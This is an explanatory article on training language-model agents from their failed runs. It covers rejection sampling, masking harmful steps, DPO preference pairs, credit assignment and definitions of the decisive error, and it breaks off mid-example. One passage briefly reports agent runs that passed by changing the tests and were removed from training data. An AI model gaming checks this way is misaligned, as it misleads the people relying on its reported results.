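# Training language-model agents on their failures: finding the decisive error and building preference pairs from it

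## Agents, failed runs and the standard ways to train on them

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly taking an action and reading the result. A coding agent that receives a bug report might search the repository for a function name, open a file, change three lines, run the program, read the error message and change the lines again. Developers often train such agents on records of earlier attempts, usually keeping only the successful ones. On hard tasks most attempts fail, so this discards most of the records. Researchers have since looked for ways to use the failures too. One family of methods finds the single step that caused the failure, pairs it with a better action, and trains the model to prefer the better action.

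### How an agent works through a task

Most of these agents follow a pattern from *ReAct* (2022), which added free-text reasoning to the agent's actions. Each step consists of the model's reasoning, its action and the observation that comes back. *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (Lan, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a simulated online shop. The agent has to buy a medium white t-shirt for under 40 dollars. It searches for "white t-shirt" and gets three shirts priced from 60 to 90 dollars. It reasons that all three cost too much and goes to the next page, where it finds a white shirt for 30 dollars. It opens that product, picks the size and buys the shirt. The purchase is its fifth action and ends the attempt.

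Software tasks follow the same pattern but produce longer records. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025), an action is a command, such as a file search or an edit, and the observation is the command's output and exit code. The agent sees only its past actions and observations, not the whole state of the machine. A "submit" command ends the attempt.

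The full record of one attempt is a run (most papers say "trajectory"). In symbols,

$$\tau = (u, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \dots, a_T, o_T),$$

where $u$ is the task instruction, $a_t$ the model's output at step $t$ with its reasoning included, and $o_t$ the observation that follows. Before step $t$ the model has the history $h_t = (u, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$. The policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the model itself, with weights $\theta$, seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Since an action is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

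When the run ends, an outcome check, such as a test suite for a coding task or a reference answer for a research question, returns $y = 1$ for success or $y = 0$ for failure. Golubev and colleagues give every step before the last a reward of zero, which is typical, so the environment returns one bit about the run's quality regardless of its length.

### Rejection sampling fine-tuning

The simplest way to train on a run is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce given text. A run mixes text that the model wrote with text that the environment wrote, and only the first kind is the model's to learn. So the trainer joins the run into one sequence of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_L$ and adds a mask $m_l$, equal to 1 if token $t_l$ belongs to an action and 0 if it belongs to the instruction or an observation. The loss, in the notation of Lan and colleagues, is

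$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} m_l \, \log \pi_\theta(t_l \mid t_{<l}).$$

The model still reads the observations, because they are in the context $t_{<l}$, but it is not trained to predict them. Every action token has the same weight in the loss, so the model learns to imitate every action in the run, including any bad ones. This is why the choice of runs matters so much.

Rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT) uses the outcome check to make that choice. The name comes from *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* by Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023). They sampled 100 solutions per question from a fine-tuned model, dropped those with a wrong answer or faulty arithmetic, removed near-duplicates, and fine-tuned on the rest together with the original data. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of grade-school problems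 rose from 35.9% to 41.7%.

The procedure is nearly the same for agents. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) created bugs in 128 real Python repositories and had an expert model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, try to fix 8,686 of them, with a limit of 75 steps and two dollars per run. Of its 17,906 attempts, 6,457 (36%) passed the tests. The team then kept at most three passing runs per task, because adding more runs of tasks that the expert solved repeatedly made the student model worse. Fine-tuning on the remaining 5,016 runs produced a 32-billion-parameter agent that fixed 40.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test.

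A model can also be trained on its own successful runs instead of an expert's. Golubev and colleagues ran their 72-billion-parameter model ten times on each of 7,249 tasks, kept the 6,548 runs that passed, and trained the model on them once. Its score on the same test rose from about 11% to about 20%. Lan and colleagues describe the two versions as stages of one loop. The model is first trained on the expert's successes, then attempts the tasks itself, and is fine-tuned again with its own successes added to the data. The last two steps are then repeated.

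RFT is the baseline that any use of failed runs has to beat, partly because it is simple to run. It needs no labels on single steps and no second model to score them, and it has few settings to tune. It is also stable. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods on the same 7-billion-parameter model. On simulated household tasks, SFT on expert runs scored 60.0 and RFT 62.9, while PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, fell to 22.1. RFT beat SFT by only half a point on shopping tasks, however, and did slightly worse than SFT on household tasks in unfamiliar rooms. Reinforcement learning has become more dependable since then (Golubev and colleagues used it to take their RFT model from 20% to 39%), but it needs far more sampling and engineering than RFT. Success-only filtering is still in ordinary use. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language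 Agents* (November 2026) kept only full-score shopping runs, which left 497 runs from 1,920 tasks for its smaller model and 567 for its larger one.

### What the filter throws away

RFT can discard most of the runs collected. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) used a public collection of about 25,000 SWE-smith runs, of which 39% were resolved and 61% unresolved. RFT discards the 61%, even though someone has already paid to generate them. Golubev and colleagues discarded a larger share. They ran each of 7,249 tasks ten times, for a total of more than 72,000 attempts, and kept about one in eleven.

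The loss is greater for tasks the model finds harder. If the model solves a task with probability $p$ and the developer samples $k$ runs, the task contributes $kp$ successes on average, and the chance that it contributes at least one is $1-(1-p)^k$. With ten runs, a task that the model solves half the time yields about five training examples, while a task that it solves one time in fifty yields none in roughly four cases out of five. As a result, the training set consists mostly of examples of what the model could already do.

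In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this bias in a widely used mathematics dataset built by rejection sampling. The dataset had no new solution for 51.1% of the hardest training questions. They kept sampling the hard questions until they had enough correct answers. This worked for mathematics, where a 7-billion-parameter model could find a correct answer to 90% of a set of competition problems when given about a hundred tries at each. The same method takes much more time and compute for agents, because each try may take dozens of steps in a live software environment.

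Training only on successful runs can also leave out tasks that no run solves. In the shopping environment, Lan and colleagues found that GPT-4, their expert, succeeded on only about 35% of the training tasks. Roughly half of the remaining tasks stayed unsolved after further rounds of RFT, so they never entered the training data. When Lan and colleagues read the failed runs on these tasks, they found that the expert did useful things the small model had not learned, such as turning to the next page of results when nothing on the first page fitted.

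### The credit assignment problem

Training on failed runs with the sign reversed is a problem because a failed run is seldom wrong throughout. In another example from Lan and colleagues, the task is to find a black wall lamp under 100 dollars. The agent rejects two products for good reasons, then clicks on a third that is plainly a table lamp. At the next step it notices the mistake and goes back to search again, but the run still fails. The final pass-or-fail result doesn't show which of these clicks were to blame, and a method that penalises all of them will discourage the recovery along with the error.

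The credit assignment problem in reinforcement learning is to work out how much each action contributed to the single result of a whole sequence. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on this problem in language models, puts typical agent runs at 10 to more than 100 turns. One coding set-up averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per run. If such a run fails because of one wrong tool call at turn 3, a penalty based only on the result is the same for that call as for each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

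There is a standard way to say what the right answer would be. Let $V(h_t)$ be the probability that the policy succeeds from history $h_t$ if it carries on as usual, and $Q(h_t, a_t)$ the probability that it succeeds if it first takes action $a_t$ and then carries on as usual. The credit due to the action is the difference, known as its advantage:

$$A(h_t, a_t) = Q(h_t, a_t) - V(h_t).$$

An action that cuts the chance of success from 60% to 10% has an advantage of −0.5, while needlessly listing a directory has an advantage near zero. The record of a run contains only one sampled outcome, so it does not give $Q$ or $V$. Estimating them requires either reading and judging the steps or rerunning the task from a point partway through.

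The problem also affects successful runs. If an agent makes a mistake, recovers and passes the tests, the mistake enters the RFT training set with full weight. This is tolerable in RFT because the mistakes in a successful run did not prevent success, whereas those in a failed run may have caused the failure.

### Preference pairs and direct preference optimization

SFT can only say "do this". To tell a model "do this rather than that", a trainer needs a preference pair: two responses to the same context, one marked better (chosen) and one worse (rejected). The usual loss for such pairs comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the amount by which training has shifted the log-probability of a response $y$:

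$$s_\theta(x, y) = \ell_\theta(x, y) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(x, y),$$

where $\ell_\theta(x, y)$ is the log-probability that the model in training gives to $y$ in context $x$, and $\ell_{\text{ref}}(x, y)$ is the log-probability that a fixed reference model gives to it.

DPO then minimises a loss on the gap between two such shifts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\{s_\theta(x, y_w) - s_\theta(x, y_l)\}\big)\Big].$$

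Here $x$ is the context, $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ is the rejected one (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"), and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the pairs in the dataset. $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it, normally taken just before this stage of training begins. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer sets.

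The formula has a derivation behind it. Suppose that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the goal is to earn high reward while staying close to the reference model, with $\beta$ as the price of moving away from it. The best policy for that goal multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

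$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. Now assume, following a common model of choice named after Bradley and Terry, that the chance of preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends only on the context, so it cancels in the subtraction. What remains is a loss on the policy alone, and the trainer never has to build a separate reward model.

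A long response has a tiny probability under any model, and a common phrase has a high one whether or not it is good advice. Subtracting the reference model's log-probability removes these differences, leaving only how far training has shifted each response. The loss depends on the gap between the shifts for the chosen and rejected responses, so it can fall even while the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one's log-probability drops further.

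The constant $\beta$ controls how quickly a pair's weight in the gradient falls as training separates its two responses. This weight is $\sigma$ of the rejected response's implicit reward minus the chosen one's, so pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly count for more. At the start of training both implicit rewards are 0 and the weight is 0.5. If training then raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 2, the weight falls to 0.40 with $\beta = 0.1$ and to 0.12 with $\beta = 0.5$. A larger $\beta$ thus keeps the policy nearer to the reference. Song and colleagues used 0.1 in two of their environments and 0.5 in the third.

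For agents, $x$ and $y$ can be defined in different ways. Song and colleagues used whole-run pairs, where $x$ is the task instruction, $y_w$ is a successful run and $y_l$ is a failed run of the same task, with observations masked as in SFT. These pairs are easy to assemble, but they don't solve the credit assignment problem, because the loss pushes down every action in the failed run. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses step-level pairs instead. Here $x$ is the history $h_t$ at one point in a failed run, $y_l$ is the agent's action at that point, and $y_w$ is a better action from the same point. The formula is the same and the training signal applies to a single decision, but that decision has to be identified first.

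### The test environments, and the size of the models

Five environments recur in the evidence. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is the simulated shop of the examples above, with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written instructions. It scores each purchase from 0 to 1 by how well it matches the request, and only a score of 1 counts as success. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turns household chores, such as heating an object and putting it away, into a text game. It has six types of task and two test sets, one with 140 tasks in rooms known from training and the other with 134 in new rooms. *ScienceWorld* (2022) simulates elementary-school science in text, with 30 kinds of task across 10 topics, and also gives partial scores. Expert runs in these three environments are short, averaging about 5 turns in WebShop, 10 in ALFWorld and 14 in ScienceWorld.

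GAIA is a set of 466 questions that require a general assistant to reason, browse the web and use other tools. In the paper that introduced it, *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), people answered 92% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%. Researchers usually test text-only agents on a subset of 103 questions, where each question changes the score by about one percentage point.

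The coding test is SWE-benchVerified, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes as 500 issues from real Python projects, screened by professional developers. The agent must edit the code so that hidden tests that failed before now pass, and tests that passed before still do. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently. Despite the screening, 59.4% of them had serious flaws, often tests that reject correct solutions. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) flagged 23% of all 500 tasks for tests that demand more than the issue states. These flaws are a problem for training on failures, because when a correct solution is wrongly scored 0, the search for the error begins even though the agent made none.

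OpenAI has stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified, and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes frontier systems as having saturated it. Researchers who study training still use it because their models are much weaker. Many of the studies use models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, far below the frontier of late 2026, though Golubev and colleagues used one with 72 billion. The best 32-billion-parameter student of Slinko and colleagues resolved 32.2% of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI reports that frontier models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on the harder SWE-Bench Pro in eight months. Small models can still improve substantially. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) took an open 30-billion-parameter model from 22.0% to 64.0% on SWE-bench Verified by training it on a large supply of real coding tasks.

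A training method that helps a small model may not help a large one. In the original RFT experiments, Yuan and colleagues saw gains of five to six points for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters but none for the 33-billion-parameter model, because its correct solutions were too similar to one another for it to learn anything new from them.

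## What happens when failed runs are used whole

RFT discards failed runs because a model might learn to imitate the errors in them. To test how much harm those errors do, researchers have fine-tuned models on whole failed runs without trying to find the mistakes. Failed runs from a strong model are good training data, but they are worse than successful runs, and mixing the two can undo part of what the model learns from the successful ones.

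### Training on a strong model's failures

Slinko and colleagues at JetBrains Research made the most direct comparison. They took 5,000 resolved and 5,000 unresolved runs from the SWE-smith collection, all generated by a stronger model, and used different combinations of them to fine-tune Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model. They tested each resulting model on SWE-bench Verified seven times and averaged the results.

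The untrained model resolves 7.0% of the issues, according to an earlier paper that used the same agent software. Training on 5,000 failed runs alone raised this to 27.7%, and training on 5,000 successful runs alone raised it to 30.9%. The failed runs therefore produced almost nine tenths of the improvement that the successful runs did.

In a blog post on the work, Slinko and colleagues explain this by saying that a student model can learn two things from a teacher's run. One is the teacher's general way of working, such as how it reasons about a bug report, searches a repository and uses its tools. The other is which choices lead to a fix. A failed run is a poor guide to which choices to make, but it still contains many examples of the general way of working. When the team read 20 failed runs by hand, they judged at most 24% of the steps to be mistakes. Most of the rest was useful exploration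 or harmless tool use. The student also had a lot to learn about basic agent work, since it started at 7.0%. A model that already used its tools well would presumably gain less from a teacher's failures.

The same experiment supports RFT, however. A model trained on all 10,000 runs resolved 28.5% of the issues, 2.4 points less than one trained on only the 5,000 successful runs. A developer who already has 5,000 successful runs does better to discard the failures than to add them unfiltered.

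Differences of this size are close to the noise. Two evaluations of the same model can differ by up to 4.8 points, and models trained on the same data with different random seeds differed by 1.1 points on average. The 27.7% for failures alone is the lowest of three training runs, which averaged 28.5%, the same as the mixed set's score. The team reports repeated training only for the failures-only sets, so the 2.4-point gap, about twice the average difference between seeds, is suggestive but not firmly established. The jump from 7.0% to about 28% is far too large to be noise.

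### Masking the harmful steps

If failed runs are mostly sound, the obvious next step is to remove the bad parts and keep the rest. Slinko and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet as a judge to label every step of the failed runs as good, unnecessary or harmful. They prompted it to work out the shortest correct route to a fix and compare each step with that route. Labelling took one call per run and cost $660 for all 5,000 failures, or about 13 cents each.

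Training then sets the mask $m_l$ in the SFT loss to 0 for every token of a harmful step. Observations are already masked this way, so the change to the training code is small. The harmful step stays in the context, so if the agent later noticed and repaired the mistake, the model learns the repair without learning the mistake.

| Training data | Issues resolved (%) |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 7.0 |
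| 5,000 failures | 28.5 (mean of three trainings) |
| 5,000 failures, harmful steps masked | 29.7 (mean of two trainings) |
| 5,000 successes (RFT) | 30.9 |
| Both sets, nothing masked | 28.5 |
| Both sets, harmful steps masked in the failures | 32.2 |
| Both sets, harmful steps masked in both | 29.4 |

With the harmful steps masked, adding the failures raised the result 1.3 points above RFT instead of lowering it (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3). That gain is hardly larger than the average difference between two seeds. The comparison on failures alone is better controlled because it covers five training runs, and it shows a gain of about the same size. The models trained with RFT and with the masked mixture each resolved 45.8% of issues at least once in seven attempts. So the masked failures seem to have made the agent more consistent on problems it could already solve, without increasing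 the number it could solve.

The judge behind this result was not very accurate when the team checked it against 444 steps they had labelled by hand. Of the steps it called harmful, 60% really were (a precision of 0.60), and it caught only 28% of the harmful steps (a recall of 0.28). It flagged 7.1% of the steps in the failed runs. If its precision and recall were the same there, about 15% of the steps in those runs were harmful, and about 11% were harmful but stayed in the loss. The experiment doesn't show whether the judge caught the most damaging errors or whether removing a minority of the harmful steps is enough.

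Masking flagged steps in the successful runs as well lowered the result to 29.4%, below RFT. The drop is surprisingly large, since the judge flagged only 4.1% of the steps in those runs, and part of it may be noise. Some of it plausibly arises because masking removes parts of the path to success, which is what models learn best from successful runs. Two in five flagged steps were probably fine, and even the real mistakes in a successful run did not prevent a fix. In an example from the blog post, the agent resolved the issue, but one step counts as a mistake because the agent began editing code before it had reproduced the bug. That breaks an instruction, but the edit may still have been part of the working solution.

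Some errors can be found more reliably and with less compute, without a judge, because the environment returns an error message. Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Lego*, used regular expressions to find these messages in the observations and masked the actions that had caused them. A typical case is a request to view lines 345 to 381 of a file that has only 380. They left errors from reproducing a bug or running tests unmasked, since a failing test is often the intended result. With the rest of their training recipe in place, masking raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 40.2% to 42.2% and a 32-billion-parameter model's from 50.4% to 52.6%.

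Most of the runs in that experiment were successes, so masking successful runs helped here, whereas it hurt in the JetBrains study. Label quality probably explains the difference. An action that triggers an error about a malformed argument is almost certainly a mistake, while a judge's opinion that an action strays from an imagined ideal route is much less certain. However, labeling by error messages misses any wrong fix that runs without an error.

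In *Teaching Text Agents to Learn Sequential Decision Making from Failure*, Kruengkrai and Yoshino use a similar signal in text-based games. They warn that learning directly from runs with failed actions, such as attempting something physically impossible, can reinforce those actions. Their training objective gives an action zero return when the game's text feedback shows that it failed.

Masking can only remove parts of a run, not improve the rest. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) describes a method for building better runs. As the teacher works, the method scores the teacher's progress against the known correct patch, which the teacher doesn't see, and keeps the shortest segments that make progress. With 1,800 curated tasks, this beat success-only fine-tuning and a version with tool-error masking by up to 10.8 points on SWE-bench Verified. That is several times the gain from masking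 in any of these studies, but the method requires a reference solution for every task and new sampling from the teacher.

### Studies in which the outcome filter made little difference

Some agent studies cast doubt on filtering runs by outcome. Han (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning*, worked with 67,074 coding runs, of which 48% had resolved their issue. Han fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model either on runs drawn at random from the whole collection or on resolved runs only, and measured how well it predicted the actions in 200 good runs kept out of training. With 500 runs, the loss (lower is better) was 0.474 for the random draw and 0.479 for resolved runs. With 1,000 runs, it was 0.414 and 0.418. These differences are negligible, whereas doubling the number of runs cut the loss by almost 13%.

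This suggests that a developer with only a few hundred runs should not throw half of them away. The JetBrains study measured something different, so the two results don't contradict each other. A model can learn a strong teacher's general way of working well from failed runs, and so get better at predicting the teacher's next action, without getting better at fixing bugs. Han used prediction loss because the untrained model resolves only about 1% of SWE-bench Verified, which makes differences in success hard to detect. But Tao and colleagues list fine-tuned models of the same size that resolve between 10% and 23%, so a direct test on real tasks should be possible with more training.

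Han also ranked the resolved runs by quality, mainly by how often the agent got an error and then tried nearly the same thing again. Choosing the best runs made no clear difference with 500 or 1,000 runs, but with 2,000 it gave a loss 3.6% lower than choosing at random. Selection may start to matter only once the model has trained on enough runs to learn the basics.

Several other results also suggest that the agent's behaviour is a better criterion than the outcome for choosing training runs. Tao and colleagues removed about 500 low-quality successful runs, including some that had cheated by changing the tests, and their model's score rose from 40.4% to 41.0%. They then added about 4,000 failed runs in which the agent had found all the faulty files but failed to repair them, and the score rose to 42.2%. Both gains are within the noise the JetBrains team measured, but they suggest that a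 failed run can be worth keeping whole if the agent did an identifiable part of the job correctly.

*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) compares ways of filtering training data for agents that train other language models. An agent trained on runs filtered only by behaviour completed at least one successful training run in all 12 test settings, compared with 10 of 12 for an agent trained on runs filtered only by outcome. This difference is weak evidence, and the comparison didn't include unfiltered runs. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of command-line agents, gives a reason to expect such results. Failed installations, version conflicts and abandoned repairs show how to diagnose a problem and recover from it, and a filter that keeps only successes can remove many of these episodes.

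### Wrong answers in mathematics

Researchers have run cleaner versions of this test in mathematics, where a run is a single long chain of reasoning with no environment. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) built two training sets from a strong reasoning model's answers to the same 19,000 questions. One set contained only solutions with a correct final answer, and the other only solutions with a wrong one. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on each set and tested it on AIME24, a set of problems from a hard high-school competition. The model scored 41.7% after training on wrong solutions and 52.8% after training on right ones. The comparison model scored 10.0% without this training, but it is the instruction-tuned version of the one they trained, so the gains are approximate. On the next year's problems, the three scores were 34.0%, 39.4% and 13.3%.

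The pattern is the same as in the JetBrains study, but the gap between successes and failures is wider. Yang and colleagues found a great deal of checking, self-correction and trying of alternatives in the wrong solutions. These behaviors appeared more often than in the right solutions, partly because wrong solutions tend to be longer. A student model that has never produced long reasoning of this kind can learn to do so from either the right or the wrong solutions.

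In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) also trained models on either right or wrong solutions to mathematics problems, then tested them on other subjects as well as mathematics. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the choice made no difference in mathematics, where both versions averaged 53.5%. On general reasoning tests, however, the version trained on wrong solutions averaged 66.2%, and the one trained on right solutions 51.4%. Across five models, the versions trained on wrong solutions scored an average of 12 points higher on these tests. The researchers argue that right solutions resemble one another, so a model soon overfits to them, while wrong solutions are more varied and keep it exploring. They trained for 20 passes over a few thousand examples, which makes overfitting more likely than in ordinary practice.

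This result is hard to interpret because many of the "wrong" solutions may have contained sound reasoning. When Tian and colleagues had another model classify the errors in the 3,660 wrong mathematics solutions, it put 2,599 (71%) in a category called "Evaluation System", a name that suggests a problem with marking the answer. In a second experiment, with questions from a broad test of academic knowledge, only 23% of the errors fell into that category, and the benefit of wrong solutions in other subjects was much smaller, at about 2 points in mathematics. The two largest models gained nothing there. The finding is a reason to doubt that correct answers are always the best training data, but it is not good evidence that reasoning errors themselves are useful.

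### Labelling the failures in the prompt

Training on an unlabelled mixture of successful and failed runs doesn't show a model which ones to imitate. In *Learning From Failure*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tried a simple remedy called negative-aware training. They had GPT-3.5 attempt mathematics problems with a calculator and factual questions with a search tool, three times each. They added a request to "generate a solution that correctly answers the question" to the prompt of every successful run, and the same request with "incorrectly" in place of "correctly" to the prompt of every failed run. They then fine-tuned on all the runs with the ordinary SFT loss. On new tasks, the trained agent always gets the "correctly" prompt.

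The model thus learns two conditional policies, one for each label. It can learn behavior common to successful and failed runs, such as how to call the calculator, from both. It learns to associate behavior specific to failed runs with the failure label, which no one uses after training.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2,000 successful runs averaged 55.9% on four sets of mathematics problems. Adding failures without a label raised the average to 63.4%, and labelling them raised it only about another point, to 64.6%. For a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5,000 successes, unlabelled failures lowered the average from 70.8% to 69.1%, while labelled ones raised it to 71.3%. Failures help most when successes are scarce and the model is weak, and unlabelled failures begin to do harm as successes become more plentiful and the model gets stronger. This fits the JetBrains result, in which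 unfiltered failures hurt a 32-billion-parameter student trained with 5,000 successes.

The source of the failures matters even more than the label. Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5's failed runs with 10,000 failures from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model of the same type as the student. Despite the labels, the average fell to 52.7%, below the 55.9% for successes alone. With 5,000 successes the drop was larger, from 64.2% to 58.0%. *ReflectRL* (2026) reports a similar pattern in reinforcement learning, where an expert's failures were far more useful than those of the target model or a weaker model.

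This is a serious limit on imitating failures. In the successful experiments above, the failed runs came from a stronger model, and the student gained mostly by copying that model's general competence. An agent that trains on its own failed runs already has whatever competence they contain. It can still learn from the errors in them, but imitation would teach it to repeat those errors, so the training has to push the model away from them.

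### Pairing a failed run with a successful one

The simplest way to do this is with whole-run pairs. Song and colleagues build theirs with a procedure called ETO, short for exploration-based trajectory optimization. It has four stages:

1. Fine-tune the model on expert runs, so that it can act competently in the environment.
2. Let this agent attempt every training task once.
3. Compare each attempt with the expert's run of the same task. The run with the higher final reward becomes the chosen one and the other the rejected one. If both have the same reward, discard the pair.
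4. Train on the pairs with the DPO loss, with the agent from the start of the round as the reference model.

The new agent can then attempt the tasks again and produce fresh failures for another round. Song and colleagues used two rounds in the shopping and science environments and one in the household environment, because performance declined with more rounds. They trained on the pairs at a tenth of the learning rate used in the first stage. The first stage is essential when the starting model is weak. When they skipped it and trained an untuned model only on pairs of its own runs, its average shopping reward fell from 17.9 to 12.5.

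ETO needs no judge, step labels or restarts from the middle of a run, but it does need a successful run to pair with each failed one. The expert runs supply these successes, so ETO leaves out tasks that the expert could not solve, as RFT does. Without such a supply, pairs can be scarce. In the peer-reviewed version of *NAT*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 repeated attempts at multi-step search questions. It answered 41% on the first attempt, a further 8% on the second and another 4% on the third, and they estimated that the total would never pass 60%. The remaining questions have no successful run to pair with a failure. In their mathematics tests, where data was also limited, DPO on pairs scored 49.6%, compared with 51.0% for fine-tuning on successes alone and 55.9% for training with labelled failures.

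ETO beat RFT in all three of its own environments, so whole-run pairs can work. The loss they use is still crude, for a reason visible in its formula.

### Why whole-run pairs dilute the error

With observations masked, the log-probability of a run is the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions, so the shift $s_\theta$ in the DPO loss is a sum too:

$$s_\theta(u, \tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)\big].$$

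Write $\tau^w$ for the successful run and $\tau^l$ for the failed one. A step of gradient descent on the loss for this pair moves the weights in the direction

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \beta\, w \left[\, \sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^w_t \mid h^w_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^l_t \mid h^l_t) \right],$$

where $w = \sigma\big(\beta\{s_\theta(u,\tau^l) - s_\theta(u,\tau^w)\}\big)$ is the weight of the pair. The second sum covers every action in the failed run, and each one has the same coefficient, $-\beta w$. Nothing in the expression depends on whether an action was a good one. The weight $w$ changes during training, but it changes for all the actions together.

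Take a failed run of 20 steps in which 19 actions were sound and one was a mistake. At the start of training $w$ is 0.5, so with $\beta = 0.1$ each action has a coefficient of −0.05. The coefficients add up to −1.0, and the mistake accounts for 5% of that. The other 95% pushes down actions that the agent should keep. (The coefficient really applies to each token, so a mistake in a short command gets an even smaller share if the sound steps contain long reasoning.)

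Suppose that training lowers the log-probability of the whole failed run by 2, spread evenly over its 20 actions. Each action's log-probability falls by 0.1, which multiplies its probability by $e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90$. If the agent made the mistake 60% of the time at that point before training, it now makes it about 54% of the time. The probability of taking all 19 sound actions again, given the same histories, falls to $e^{-1.9} \approx 0.15$ of its earlier value. If the whole reduction had fallen on the mistake instead, the mistake's probability would have dropped from 60% to about 8%, and the probabilities of the sound actions would not have changed. The loss is the same in both cases, so minimising it does not favour the second.

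In practice the damage is smaller than this, because training also raises the probability of the actions in the successful run. If both runs begin with the same actions and observations, the terms for those steps cancel. Even when the wording differs, raising the probability of a sensible search in one run tends to raise the probability of a similar search in the other. Over many pairs, typical mistakes appear mostly in the failed runs while sound actions appear in both, so the average gradient carries information about which actions are bad, which is presumably why whole-run pairs improve agents at all.

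The cancellation is weakest after the mistake. Suppose the two runs agree for eight steps and the failed run goes wrong at the ninth. The first eight terms cancel, but the remaining 12 all lower the probability of the failed run's actions, 11 of which came after the mistake. The successful run has no steps from that situation, so it doesn't directly offset the effect on those 11 actions. Some of them may have been reasonable attempts to recover, which the agent then learns to avoid. Independent runs also seldom match word for word, even at the start, because every action includes free-text reasoning.

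The longer a failed run is, the smaller the share of the downward push that falls on a single mistake. In a failed run as long as ETO's expert runs (about 5 to 14 turns), one mistake would receive between 7% and 20% of the push. At 64 turns, the average length of the resolved coding runs that Han used, it would receive 1.6%. Good results on short shopping tasks are therefore weak evidence that whole-run pairs will work for coding agents.

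Song and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that ETO treats a failed run as if the agent had gone wrong from the beginning, whereas in realistic cases "the agent may start executing incorrect actions from some intermediate step". They also tried pairs of single actions, using the final reward to decide which action was better, but these did worse than whole-run pairs, possibly because the final reward gave too inaccurate an estimate of each action's quality. For future work, they suggest having GPT-4 identify the bad action and collecting an expert's continuation from that point.

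## Deciding which step counts as the error

To find the bad action in a failed run, a developer first has to decide what counts as one. Papers use at least four definitions, which can lead to different steps being chosen in the same run, but they use the terms "root cause", "critical step" and "first error" interchangeably.

### Four definitions

The first mistake is the earliest error in a run, even if the agent later corrected it. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) used this definition in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* to label 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. They count a step as an error only if the agent committed to something (reading a file does not count), the step was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and it led away from a solution.

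*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents, in which human experts marked the decisive step.

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) looks for the earliest error from which the agent does not recover. It also calls this error the first "unrecoverable" failure, which is a stronger condition, since agents often fail to undo errors that they could easily have undone. Taken literally, "unrecoverable" suggests a fourth candidate, the point of no return, which is the last step from which success was still possible.

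The steps that could count as the error can be far apart. In an invented example, a shopping agent must buy a blue teapot that holds at least one litre and costs less than 40 dollars.

1. The agent searches for "blue teapot".
2. It opens the price filter.
3. It sets the limit to 400 dollars instead of 40.
4. It turns to the second page of results, where every teapot costs more than 90 dollars.
5. It notices the slip and resets the limit to 40.
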